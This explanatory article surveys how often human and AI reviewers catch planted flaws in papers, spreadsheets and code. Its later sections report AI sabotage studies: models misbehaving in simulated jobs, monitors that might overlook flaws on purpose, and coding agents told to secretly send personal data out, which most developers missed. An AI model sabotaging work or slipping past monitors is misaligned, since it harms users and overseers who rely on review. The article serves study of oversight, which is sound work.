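# How often human and AI reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws

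## What is a catch rate, and why plant flaws to measure it?

A catch rate is the share of deliberately planted flaws that a reviewer finds. To measure it, researchers plant flaws in a computer program, a scientific paper, a data analysis or an experiment, list where each one is, and give the work to a reviewer who has not seen the list. The reviewer may be a person, an AI model or a team of both. The researchers then count how many of the listed flaws the reviewer found.

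The catch rate matters more now that AI systems write code, run experiments and report the results. If such a system deliberately put a flaw into its work, the people relying on that work would need a reviewer to notice it, and they would want to know beforehand how often reviewers do. They can't calculate this from past reviews, because a company can count the sabotage its reviewers found but not the sabotage they missed. Testers who plant the flaws know the total. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, the catch rate is 60%.

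Other yardsticks have the same or a similar gap. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, notes that when authors withdraw a paper, their explanations often fail to specify the error. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. He considered human peer review as the standard but found its quality too uneven. He was also dissatisfied with having AI models grade one another, since they might all miss the same kind of error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) adds a practical reason from OpenAI's work on models that review code. Paid raters may struggle to check an obscure criticism of a program or to notice what a review has left out. They agreed more often about which review was better when they were given a description of a known bug.

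Someone still has to decide whether a reviewer's remark matches an entry on the list, and a lenient judge inflates the catch rate. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) checks for this with six sham defects per document. The researchers shuffled descriptions of the sham defects in with those of the real ones, and AI judges from three model families matched the reviewers' findings to the combined list. Any match to a sham defect was a judging mistake. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a stricter rule. Its creators planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions, then showed an AI judge the altered step and, separately, the original step. A catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original, so a judge that objected to everything would have scored zero. Half of the defects misstated a rule or formula without changing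 any digits, and the four judges marked at most about a third of these as errors.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 programs. Fifty contain one planted flaw each and the other 150 are sound. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flawed programs | Sound programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Reviewer lets it pass | 10 | 120 | 130 |
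| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Many papers call this recall, or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 30 of 150, or 20%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that point at a real flaw, here 40 of 70, or 57%. Precision matters to whoever has to follow up the flags. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all reviewed items that are flawed (25% here), because the same reviewer raises more false alarms per catch when flaws are rarer.

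A catch rate means little without the false-positive rate or precision, since a reviewer who flags every program catches every flaw. Most reviewers are more selective and flag an item only when their suspicion passes a certain level, called a threshold. Suppose the reviewer in the table scores each program from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 50. If the reviewer lowers the threshold to 30 without learning anything new about the programs, they might flag 46 of the flawed programs and 60 of the sound ones. The catch rate would rise to 92%, but the false-positive rate would double to 40% and precision would fall to 43%.

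Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare reviewers without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a reviewer rates a random flawed item as more suspicious than a random sound one, with a tie counted as half. The table gives 50 × 150 = 7,500 such pairs, so a reviewer who rates the flawed program as more suspicious in 6,000 of them, with no ties, has an AUROC of 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use in practice, so it cannot replace a catch rate at a stated false-positive rate.

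Prose reviews usually have no score, but the same trade-off appears in their length. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique of a program made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

False alarms are harder to count than catches because the material already had flaws before any were planted. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), people tested a program containing 37 seeded defects from earlier studies, and the new study turned up one more that nobody had known about. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work, counts every finding that matches no planted error as a false positive, even when the reviewer has correctly identified an older defect. This understates precision by an unknown amount. Xi and colleagues tried to limit the problem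 by planting errors only in papers that had passed peer review at a major conference. Litvak did not measure false positives, because experts would have had to check whether every comment was valid.

When several reviewers work on the same material, researchers report a pooled catch rate, which is the share of flaws found by at least one reviewer or in at least one reading. Some papers call this union recall. If two reviewers each find 12 of 20 planted flaws and eight of those are the same, together they have found 16, so the pooled catch rate is 80%. If they had both found the same 12, the pooled rate would be 60%.

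### Suspecting, locating and repairing

A "catch" could mean that a reviewer calls an item suspicious, points to the flaw in it, or repairs the flaw. A good score on one of these does not guarantee a good score on the others.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, measured how often AI models reach a correct verdict but give the wrong explanation. They gave ten models 114 functions with real security vulnerabilities, along with the repaired version of each, and asked whether the code was vulnerable and why. These flaws occurred naturally, but the method also works for planted ones. In 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%), the model gave the wrong cause. In one case Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, correctly flagged a function but blamed a harmless line and praised the faulty line as good practice. A developer who followed that report would have left the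 bug in place. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause for fewer than 10%.

Guessing explains part of this. The models got 2,394 of 4,560 verdicts right, or 52.5%, on a set where half the samples were vulnerable and random guessing would have scored 50%. A reviewer that close to chance will fairly often be right without a good reason. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a strong current model explains its verdicts, but good evidence that scoring verdicts alone can make a reviewer look far more capable than it is.

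Asking the reviewer to locate the flaw removes most of the lucky hits, but the score then depends on how many places the reviewer may name. On the *FLAWS* benchmark, OpenAI's GPT 5 located the planted error in 19.2% of cases with three guesses and in 39.1% with ten. A reviewer that is good at locating flaws can also be prone to false alarms. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) compared 27 models on finding the vulnerable files in a code base and on reporting nothing when the code base had already been fixed. GPT-5.5 was the best at locating vulnerable files but was comparatively prone to reporting files in fixed code. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano located few vulnerable files and raised few false alarms. The paper notes that reporting nothing is an ambiguous result, because a model that barely engages with the task also reports nothing.

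The ability to do a task also doesn't guarantee the ability to find mistakes in someone else's work. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models located errors in students' solutions less reliably than they solved the problems.

Finding a flaw is often harder than repairing it once its location is known. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed that the models of that year generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in unambiguous cases, but could correct a mistake when told where it was. More recent work found a similar pattern in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The benchmark EVMbench scores detection by having a model judge how many of the known vulnerabilities appear in an agent's report. It scores repair separately, by checking that the program still passes its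 original tests and that attacks on it fail. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AI agents repaired 39% of the vulnerabilities unaided and 94% with hints about where to look. EVMbench's creators concluded that discovery is the main bottleneck, but *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) disputes this.

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) shows that detecting, identifying and repairing an error are separate abilities. It studies models that translate plain-language questions into formal specifications for data analysis. The models could detect that a specification was probably wrong but struggled to identify the error. When the researchers named the type of error and showed examples of the fix, the models repaired most types, although some repairs introduced new errors.

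Which ability matters depends on what happens after the review. Suspicion alone is enough if the next step is to stop the work and call in an expert. It is much less useful to a programmer who has to search 10,000 lines and has no expert to call.

### Error seeding

Programmers planted flaws long before AI reviewers existed, but they did it to estimate how many real bugs a program still contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits the idea to Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, and relates it to how biologists count fish. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of tagged fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population is tagged. In software, planted errors take the place of tagged fish.

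Suppose a team plants 20 flaws in a program and its reviewer finds 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%. On the way the reviewer also finds 30 flaws that nobody planted. If the reviewer catches real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, those 30 are 60% of the real flaws:

real flaws in total ≈ real flaws found × (flaws planted ÷ planted flaws found) = 30 × (20 ÷ 12) = 50

About 20 real flaws therefore remain in the program. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997), a column edited by the software engineer Steve McConnell, applies the formula to a larger case. Testers who have found 31 of 50 planted defects and 600 real ones should expect about 967 real defects in total, with about 367 still to find.

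The estimate is rough when few flaws are planted. If the reviewer in the first example had found 13 planted flaws instead of 12, the formula would give 46 real flaws, with 16 remaining. With 11, it would give about 55, with 25 remaining. A difference of one planted flaw therefore changes the estimate of remaining flaws by about a fifth or more. Rereading the same flaws is a poor substitute for planting more. In the *Elephant-Goldfish* experiment, 423 chances to catch one type of defect came from only 141 distinct defects, which the reviewers read three times each.

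The formula assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find. The 1977 report makes this assumption but questions it in the same chapter, since some errors seem easy for any tester to find and others hard. If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the formula underestimates how many real flaws remain. For example, if the reviewer who caught 60% of the planted flaws caught only 30% of the real ones, the 30 real flaws found would be 30% of 100, leaving 70 rather than the 20 the formula estimated. If planted flaws are harder to find, the formula overestimates how many remain, and the team keeps looking for bugs that do not exist.

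There is little evidence on whether planted flaws are harder or easier to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs that contractors had inserted into code with natural bugs, which AI models had made unprompted. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average. But a person had already caught every natural bug in the comparison, which makes natural bugs look easier to spot than they are.

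One solution is to estimate each type of error separately, and the 1977 report develops models for doing this. Litvak proposes something similar for scientific papers. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the planted errors of some type, he would assume that there are ten times as many real errors of that type as they have found. If they catch none of the planted errors, the method can't estimate how many real ones exist. This happened in his own test, where every system he tried missed the same seven of the 100 errors. All seven were omissions, places where he had deleted information that a reader would need.

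### Honest errors, planted flaws and sabotage

Error seeding was meant for honest errors, which are defects the author did not intend. A planted flaw is intentional, but someone has recorded where it is and can remove it after the test. Sabotage is a flaw that an author introduces to mislead or harm people who rely on the work. In software, it can be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose. A comparison sign that points the wrong way could be an honest error, a planted flaw or sabotage, and a reviewer who sees only the code may be unable to tell which.

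Intent is hard to establish, even for researchers who look for it. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, placed the company's Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the runs, and the researchers attributed many of these cases to overeagerness, meaning excessive role-playing and too strong a drive to complete the goal. A catch rate measures how often a reviewer would notice something harmful, rather than how often a model does it. Testers can measure it by planting flaws, without having to determine motive, though a saboteur might choose different kinds of flaws than a tester would.

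When an AI system is the author, the reviewer is often an AI system too, which researchers call a monitor. A monitor is trusted if researchers assume it will not help the author deceive, usually because it is a weaker model. The capability gap is how much more capable the author is than the monitor. An untrusted monitor is often the same model as the author, which removes the gap, but it might overlook flaws on purpose.

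## How many planted errors do people find in papers and analyses?

Medical journals have tested their human reviewers with planted errors since the 1990s. In the main experiments, reviewers reported on average between a quarter and a third of the serious errors in a paper. People who inspected spreadsheets found half or more of the errors, but their task was narrower.

### Errors in medical papers

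In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a general medical journal, and two colleagues put eight deliberate errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish. They sent the altered paper to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. The median reviewer reported two of the eight errors (25%). Nobody reported more than five, and 16% reported none.

The researchers tested whether reviewers find more errors when they must sign their reports or when they cannot see who wrote the paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) describes four groups that covered every combination of the two conditions, and a fifth that received the paper as an ordinary submission, unaware of any experiment. Neither condition made a difference, and the group averages were all between 1.7 and 2.1 errors. The averages combine the fifth group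 with one that differed only in knowing about the study, so they do not show whether that knowledge made reviewers more careful.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a fictitious paper about a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to its reviewers and got 203 reviews back. On average, the reviewers identified about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions.

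In the largest of these experiments, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) followed about 600 BMJ reviewers over three papers. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials were about ways of organising clinical work, which reviewers from any medical field could follow. The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. They had three weeks and the journal's standard guidance, so they were writing an ordinary review rather than looking for a known number of errors. Two researchers independently counted the planted errors that each review reported, and their counts agreed closely.

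In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). By the later papers, some reviewers had received training and the weaker ones had tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, against 2.67 for those who carried on. The small rise therefore does not show that reviewers improved with practice.

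Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the paper with the average of 2.58, so it was not unusual for one reviewer to find a single major error and another to find four. When an editor sends a paper to only one reviewer, the number of errors caught depends considerably on who that reviewer is.

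The setting may have biased the results in either direction. Schroter and colleagues point out that reviewers might try less hard on a paper they know is artificial, or harder because someone is watching. The papers were also much worse than those the BMJ normally sends out for review. Some reviewers searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. They then either assumed the work must be good or looked harder because they realised someone had added errors.

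### Which errors reviewers report

In all three BMJ papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance could influence which group a participant joined. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named this error. Any course on judging clinical trials covers it, and a reviewer can check for it by reading one part of the methods section. Schroter and colleagues say editors should not expect reviewers to notice errors concerning the study's context in particular.

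Reviewers reported minor errors less often than major ones. According to Houghton, they reported on average between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five minor errors in each paper, or about a fifth. This may be partly by choice, since a reviewer who thinks a trial is worthless has little reason to mention its small mistakes.

A paper's conclusion can also affect how closely people read the rest of it. Emerson and colleagues gave reviewers one of two versions of a fabricated paper, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-effect version. They also gave the identical methods section a higher score in the positive version. Catch rates measured on papers that report no effect may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in papers with positive results.

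### Does training help?

Schroter and colleagues ran the BMJ trial to test whether a short course improves reviewing. They randomly assigned the reviewers to three groups. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another received a self-teaching package by post, based on the same materials, and the control group received nothing. The second paper followed two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

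| Group | Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) | 84% |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found almost one more major error on average than untrained reviewers. The gap was smaller on the third paper and no longer statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for each reviewer's starting level and for the number of comparisons. The trained reviewers' count still rose slightly, but the untrained reviewers' count rose more, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the trained reviewers had forgotten what they learned. The trial can't show why the untrained reviewers' count rose more, because the third paper was different and so were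 the reviewers who were missing.

Dropout may also have made the self-teaching package look more effective than it was. The researchers suspect that the people who never opened it were also the ones who did not return a second review, which would leave mostly diligent reviewers in the average.

All three papers were bad enough to reject, so a higher rejection rate counts as an improvement. But the trial included no sound paper, so it could not show how many false alarms came with that increase. Training might have made reviewers better at telling good work from bad, or only more willing to reject papers. The extra errors they found suggest that at least some of the change was real skill.

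Reviewers thought more highly of the training than its results warranted. About four in five participants in each trained group expected their reviews to improve. A smaller trial with junior doctors found a similar mismatch. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) sent 78 neurology residents at nine American programmes five papers over a year, each with ten deliberate errors. Half of the residents were supposed to discuss each review with a senior colleague. Afterwards, those with a mentor rated the improvement in their understanding of research methods at an average of 3.69 on a five-point scale, against 2.61 for the others. But their reviews were not measurably better, and neither were their scores on a test of statistics and epidemiology.

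The residents' trial scored the overall quality of each review but did not report how many planted errors were found, so it gives no catch rate. The number of residents submitting reviews fell from 64 for the first paper to 44 for the last. Mentored residents who answered a question about their meetings had attended an average of 2.8 out of four. With a small group and limited mentoring, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from mentoring.

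Reviews of the wider evidence on training are only slightly more encouraging. Bruce and colleagues combined the randomised trials available by 2015 and found that training did not improve reviewers' reports. Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of journal and grant reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Both findings can be true, because a reviewer can spot one more error without writing a noticeably better report.

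Adding a statistical reviewer appears more promising than giving reviewers a one-day course, which is a poor substitute for years of statistical training. In two trials that Bruce and colleagues combined, papers that also went to a statistical reviewer ended up 0.58 standard deviations higher in quality, a moderate improvement. Those trials rated the final papers and did not count planted errors, so they are only indirect evidence about catch rates.

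### Do reviewers stop listing errors once they decide to reject?

Reviewers who find a fatal flaw may see no point in listing the others, in which case the counts above understate what they noticed. In *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015) advise reviewers who find a flaw that no revision could repair to stop there, describe it and mention that they did not review the rest. A participant in Godlee's experiment wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, then stopped and offered to supply more on request. Schroter and colleagues also accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn the paper.

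In both the BMJ trial and Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. In Baxt's experiment, they identified 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who wanted a revision and 17% for the 15 who would have accepted the paper. One might expect the opposite pattern if early stopping explained most of the low counts.

That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because noticing errors leads people to reject a paper. A reviewer who has decided to recommend rejection has less reason to list every error, so one who listed four might have noticed seven. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection are more useful here, since anyone who asks for a revision has to tell the authors what to fix. Fewer than 40% of these BMJ reviewers reported the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers found most often. At least 30% of reviewers did not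 recommend rejecting the first paper, so at least 18% of all its reviewers neither recommended rejection nor reported its most frequently noticed error.

The training results also suggest that deciding to reject a paper doesn't drastically shorten a reviewer's list of errors. Reviewers with the self-teaching package rejected the second paper more often than the control group, yet listed about one more error. This isn't conclusive either, because the training may have encouraged people to write everything down.

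So some reviewers do stop early, but the extent is unknown. The published catch rates are best read as minimums for reviewers who recommended rejection. For the other reviewers, the rates are probably close to the share of the errors they noticed and thought important.

How much missed errors matter depends on what the review is for. If an editor only needs to keep a bad paper out of the journal, finding one fatal flaw is enough, and the reviewer's recommendation matters more than the list of errors. On the first BMJ paper, 70% of the reviewers who carried on with the study and 58% of those who dropped out recommended rejection, far above the 29% catch rate for individual errors. But if the authors plan to correct and use the paper, any error the reviewers don't list may survive. The same applies to a data analysis that a company plans to fix and act on.

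### Errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet experiments largely avoid early stopping because the researchers ask people to find all the errors, not to decide whether the work deserves publication. In *An Empirical Study of Spreadsheet Error-Finding Performance* (1993), Dennis Galletta and colleagues found that accountants and business students caught a little over half of the errors planted in spreadsheets.

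In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had students inspect a spreadsheet with planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%.

The groups did well, but not as well as three independent readers would. If each person independently had a 63% chance of catching any given error, all three would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The groups missed 17%. Presumably some errors were hard for everyone, so people in the same group tended to miss the same ones. A group may also talk a member out of a correct finding.

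Inspecting a small spreadsheet is a different task from reviewing a clinical trial, so the higher detection rates for spreadsheets than for medical papers do not mean that spreadsheet inspectors are better reviewers. A wrong formula is visible in the spreadsheet, and an inspector can recalculate the cell. A trial reviewer has to judge whether the design, analysis and conclusions fit together, usually without the data, and then decide which objections are worth making.

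Checking a data analysis written by an AI system involves parts of both tasks. Checking a formula or a line of code resembles spreadsheet inspection, and a careful person working alone might still miss a third or more of the errors. Judging whether the analysis answers the right question, or whether its conclusion follows, is closer to peer review, where people reported far fewer of the planted errors. An AI system can also produce a long, fluent analysis in minutes, whereas the spreadsheet participants had a small piece of work to check and knew they were looking for errors.

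## How often do programmers notice a planted vulnerability or malicious change?

Programmers who review a short piece of code without a reminder about security catch between 3% and 65% of planted vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), depending on the type. They catch far more when asked to look for security problems. In a 2026 experiment where AI coding agents had a harmful aim, developers working without a monitor kept the malicious code out in only 5 of 88 sessions.

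### Reviewing code without a warning

At most software companies, another programmer reviews each change before it goes into the product. The reviewer looks for ordinary bugs, confusing names and untidy structure as well as security flaws.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, which suggests that they differed in how readily they flagged something as well as in skill.

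Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite that experiment as a sign that manual review finds relatively few vulnerabilities. In their own, they asked 146 people, most of them professional programmers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. They told participants the study was about code review and did not mention security.

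Each participant received one of two versions at random. In both, the planted vulnerability was that the program trusted whatever the user typed. One version put the user's text straight into a database query, so an attacker could type a command that the database would run. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks. The other version did not check the range of a number, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

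After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These percentages come from the paper's counts. Its text gives 18% for the unchecked number in the first review, but 14 of 66 is 21%, and the paper's odds ratio matches the counts.

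Both vulnerabilities have the same cause and similar fixes, so the difference between 65% and 21% probably reflects how familiar each one looks. Reviewers who caught the SQL injection gave one explanation most often, that it was common and easy to notice. An overall catch rate for vulnerabilities therefore depends heavily on which ones the testers plant.

The researchers also planted an ordinary bug in both versions to check that participants were making an effort. About half (76 of 146) found it. Those who did were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability, so carelessness alone does not explain why people missed it.

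After the warning, 13 of the 28 reviewers who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Some of the improvement could have come from reading the code twice, since no comparison group reread it without a warning. Rereading alone probably did little, because nobody reported the ordinary bug the second time, although by then they were looking for a vulnerability. The warning didn't say where the flaw was, and eight reviewers who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

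### Does it help to ask for a security review?

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a security instruction by giving it to only some reviewers. They randomly assigned 150 participants, again mostly working programmers, to four groups. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted vulnerabilities. It could write a user's password and email address into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

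The control group received no special instruction. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability is. Two of these groups also received a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some of them irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven, all relevant.

| Group | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 | Catch rate for both flaws together |
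|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| Security instruction (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 44 of 82 (54%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 36 of 70 (51%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |

The paper prints 61% for the MD5 result in the last row, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

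Its main finding is that reviewers with the instruction were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This is a ratio of odds, not of catch rates. The odds are the number of flaws found divided by the number missed:

without the instruction: 8 ÷ 58 ≈ 0.14

with the instruction alone: 44 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.16

The second figure is about eight times the first, but the catch rate itself rose from 12% to 54%, a little over four times. That is still a large effect for a few sentences of instruction. The BMJ's full-day workshop had a smaller effect, although the tasks differ and the programmers knew which kind of flaw to look for.

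The checklists had no measurable benefit, even though both contained questions that pointed to the planted flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 thought it had helped. Others did not know enough to benefit from it. One reviewer had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice, so a question about the method would be little help to them.

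Neither paper reports how many false alarms reviewers raised, so a lower threshold for reporting problems may explain part of the instruction's effect. Reviewers who concentrate on security might also miss more ordinary bugs. The 2022 experiment could not test this because its code contained only the two vulnerabilities.

Programmers seem to need the reminder at work as well. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on in code review, and only nine mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. The control group's 12% catch rate fits the unprompted answers better than the prompted ones. Braz and colleagues also cite an analysis of the Chromium browser project in which about 1% of review comments concerned potential security flaws.

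The participants in both experiments were volunteers, unlike the paid reviewers whom McAleese and colleagues compared with AI critics. The experimenters gave five dollars to charity for each complete response and excluded people who showed no sign of having done the review. The catch rates are therefore for programmers who read the code, and may overstate how many vulnerabilities a company's reviewers would catch on a busy day.

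### Five hours with a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits a program's files and runs commands, often for hours at a time. The developer who approves its work may be its only reviewer. *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, an issue of Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's newsletter on software research, describes an experiment in which Northeastern University researchers tested how well 107 developers noticed such sabotage.

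Each developer spent five hours building an online shop with one of four advanced coding agents. The work had five parts, each with automated tests to pass. The researchers had instructed every agent to also send personal data to an outside computer. The data were synthetic, and the developers learned about the sabotage only afterwards. Most were well qualified to notice it, since 86% of the whole sample reported a background related to security and 70% had more than three years of coding experience.

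Of the 107 developers, 88 worked without a monitor. In 83 of their sessions (94%), the malicious code ended up in the program. The rate was 94% to 100% with the three most capable agents and 82% with the fourth, partly because the fourth agent's messages to the developer sometimes revealed its aim. Some of the few catches may therefore be due more to that agent's mistakes than to developers reading the code carefully.

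The other 19 developers had a monitor, a cheaper AI model that watched the agent and displayed security warnings. It flagged the sabotage in 16 of the 19 sessions (84%), but nine of the 16 developers who saw a correct warning merged the code anyway. In total, 12 of the 19 developers (63%) merged the malicious code, including all three whose monitor missed it.

The share of sabotage that the monitor and the developer stopped together is the monitor's catch rate multiplied by the share of correct warnings that led the developer to keep the code out:

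16/19 × 7/16 = 7/19 ≈ 37%

The monitor flagged 84% of the sabotage, more than twice the share that was actually stopped, so a test of the monitor alone would have been misleading. The monitor still appears to have helped a great deal, since developers without one kept the code out in only 6% of sessions. It is much less certain how often people ignore a correct warning. They did so in 56% of cases, but there were only 16 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 80%.

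Developers' trust in coding agents rose slightly during the session, from an average of 3.52 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, then fell to 2.98 when they learned about the sabotage. According to the newsletter, they judged the agent by whether the tests passed. The 11 people it counts as catching the sabotage had started with less trust than the 94 who missed it (3.18 against 3.56). Wary people may read more carefully, but 11 is a small group, and they may have differed in other ways.

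Research-Driven Engineering Leadership also concludes that seniority offered no protection. Of the nine developers who merged the code despite a correct warning, 67% had more than three years of experience, close to the 70% in the whole sample. But only 44% of the nine had a security background, compared with 86% of all participants. If both figures use the same definition, security knowledge may have helped people respond to the warning, though nine people are too few to be sure.

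The experiment covered one application, one kind of harm and one simple monitor. Code that sends data to an outside computer contains something specific for a reviewer to find. A subtly wrong calculation might be harder to notice, or the automated tests might catch it. Every agent had the harmful aim, so the experiment could not measure how often developers or the monitor would raise false alarms in harmless sessions. Because the researchers told the agents to misbehave, the results don't measure how often coding agents do so on their own.

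The 6% also cannot be compared directly with the 54% for programmers who were given a security instruction. Those programmers only had to read 160 lines, whereas the developers in the Northeastern experiment were trying to finish an application, and reviewing the agent's code was only part of the job. The Northeastern result is therefore a better guide to everyday work with coding agents, but a poorer measure of how well people can find malicious code when they look for it.

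### Not reading, not recognising and not acting

A flaw can get past a reviewer who never reads the code, who reads it without recognising the flaw, or who recognises it and approves the work anyway. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, more training won't help a reviewer who approves changes without reading them.

The Northeastern experiment provides the most direct evidence of developers approving code without reading it. Six of the nine developers who merged the code after a correct warning had barely reviewed it. One participant said, "I'm always used to clicking approve directly." But nine developers is a very small group, and their behavior does not establish why the malicious code got through in the 83 sessions without a monitor. Some developers in those sessions may have read the code and seen nothing wrong.

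Reviewers don't seem to skip code just because they think an AI system wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of them. Participants looked longer at passages with the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code, and scanned them about as thoroughly as passages without it. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them catch more.

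Those participants worked in a laboratory with an eye tracker and had up to ten minutes for each file. Someone in the fourth hour of building an online shop has more reason to skim, especially if the tests are passing. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. The Northeastern developers similarly relied on test results.

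The strongest evidence is for reviewers reading the code but not recognising the flaw. In the 2021 experiment, 45 of the 66 reviewers given code with the unchecked number reviewed it and left at least one comment, but never found the flaw, even after the researchers told them that there was a vulnerability.

Reviewers may miss the MD5 flaw for at least two reasons. They may not know that MD5 is unsafe, or they may know but be thinking about something else. The 2022 experiment makes it possible to estimate how much each reason contributed. Because the security instruction was randomly assigned, about 61% of the control group should also have been able to catch the flaw if asked to look for security problems. Without the instruction, only 21% did. Of the 79% who missed it, about half (40 percentage points) probably did so because they weren't looking for that kind of flaw. The other half would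 probably have missed it even with the instruction, and may have needed more knowledge or a more careful reading.

When control-group members who missed the MD5 flaw explained why, they cited a lack of knowledge or experience ten times and a focus on other matters five times. But people who have just learned that they missed something may not know whether a reminder would have helped them spot it, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence.

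People who write code with AI assistants can also fail to think of security risks they know about. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them complete coding tasks with an AI assistant. None of those who did the tasks included security requirements in their first request, even if they had just discussed the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. The researchers planted no flaws, so the study doesn't provide a catch rate, but it suggests that an engineer who can explain a vulnerability may still not check for it.

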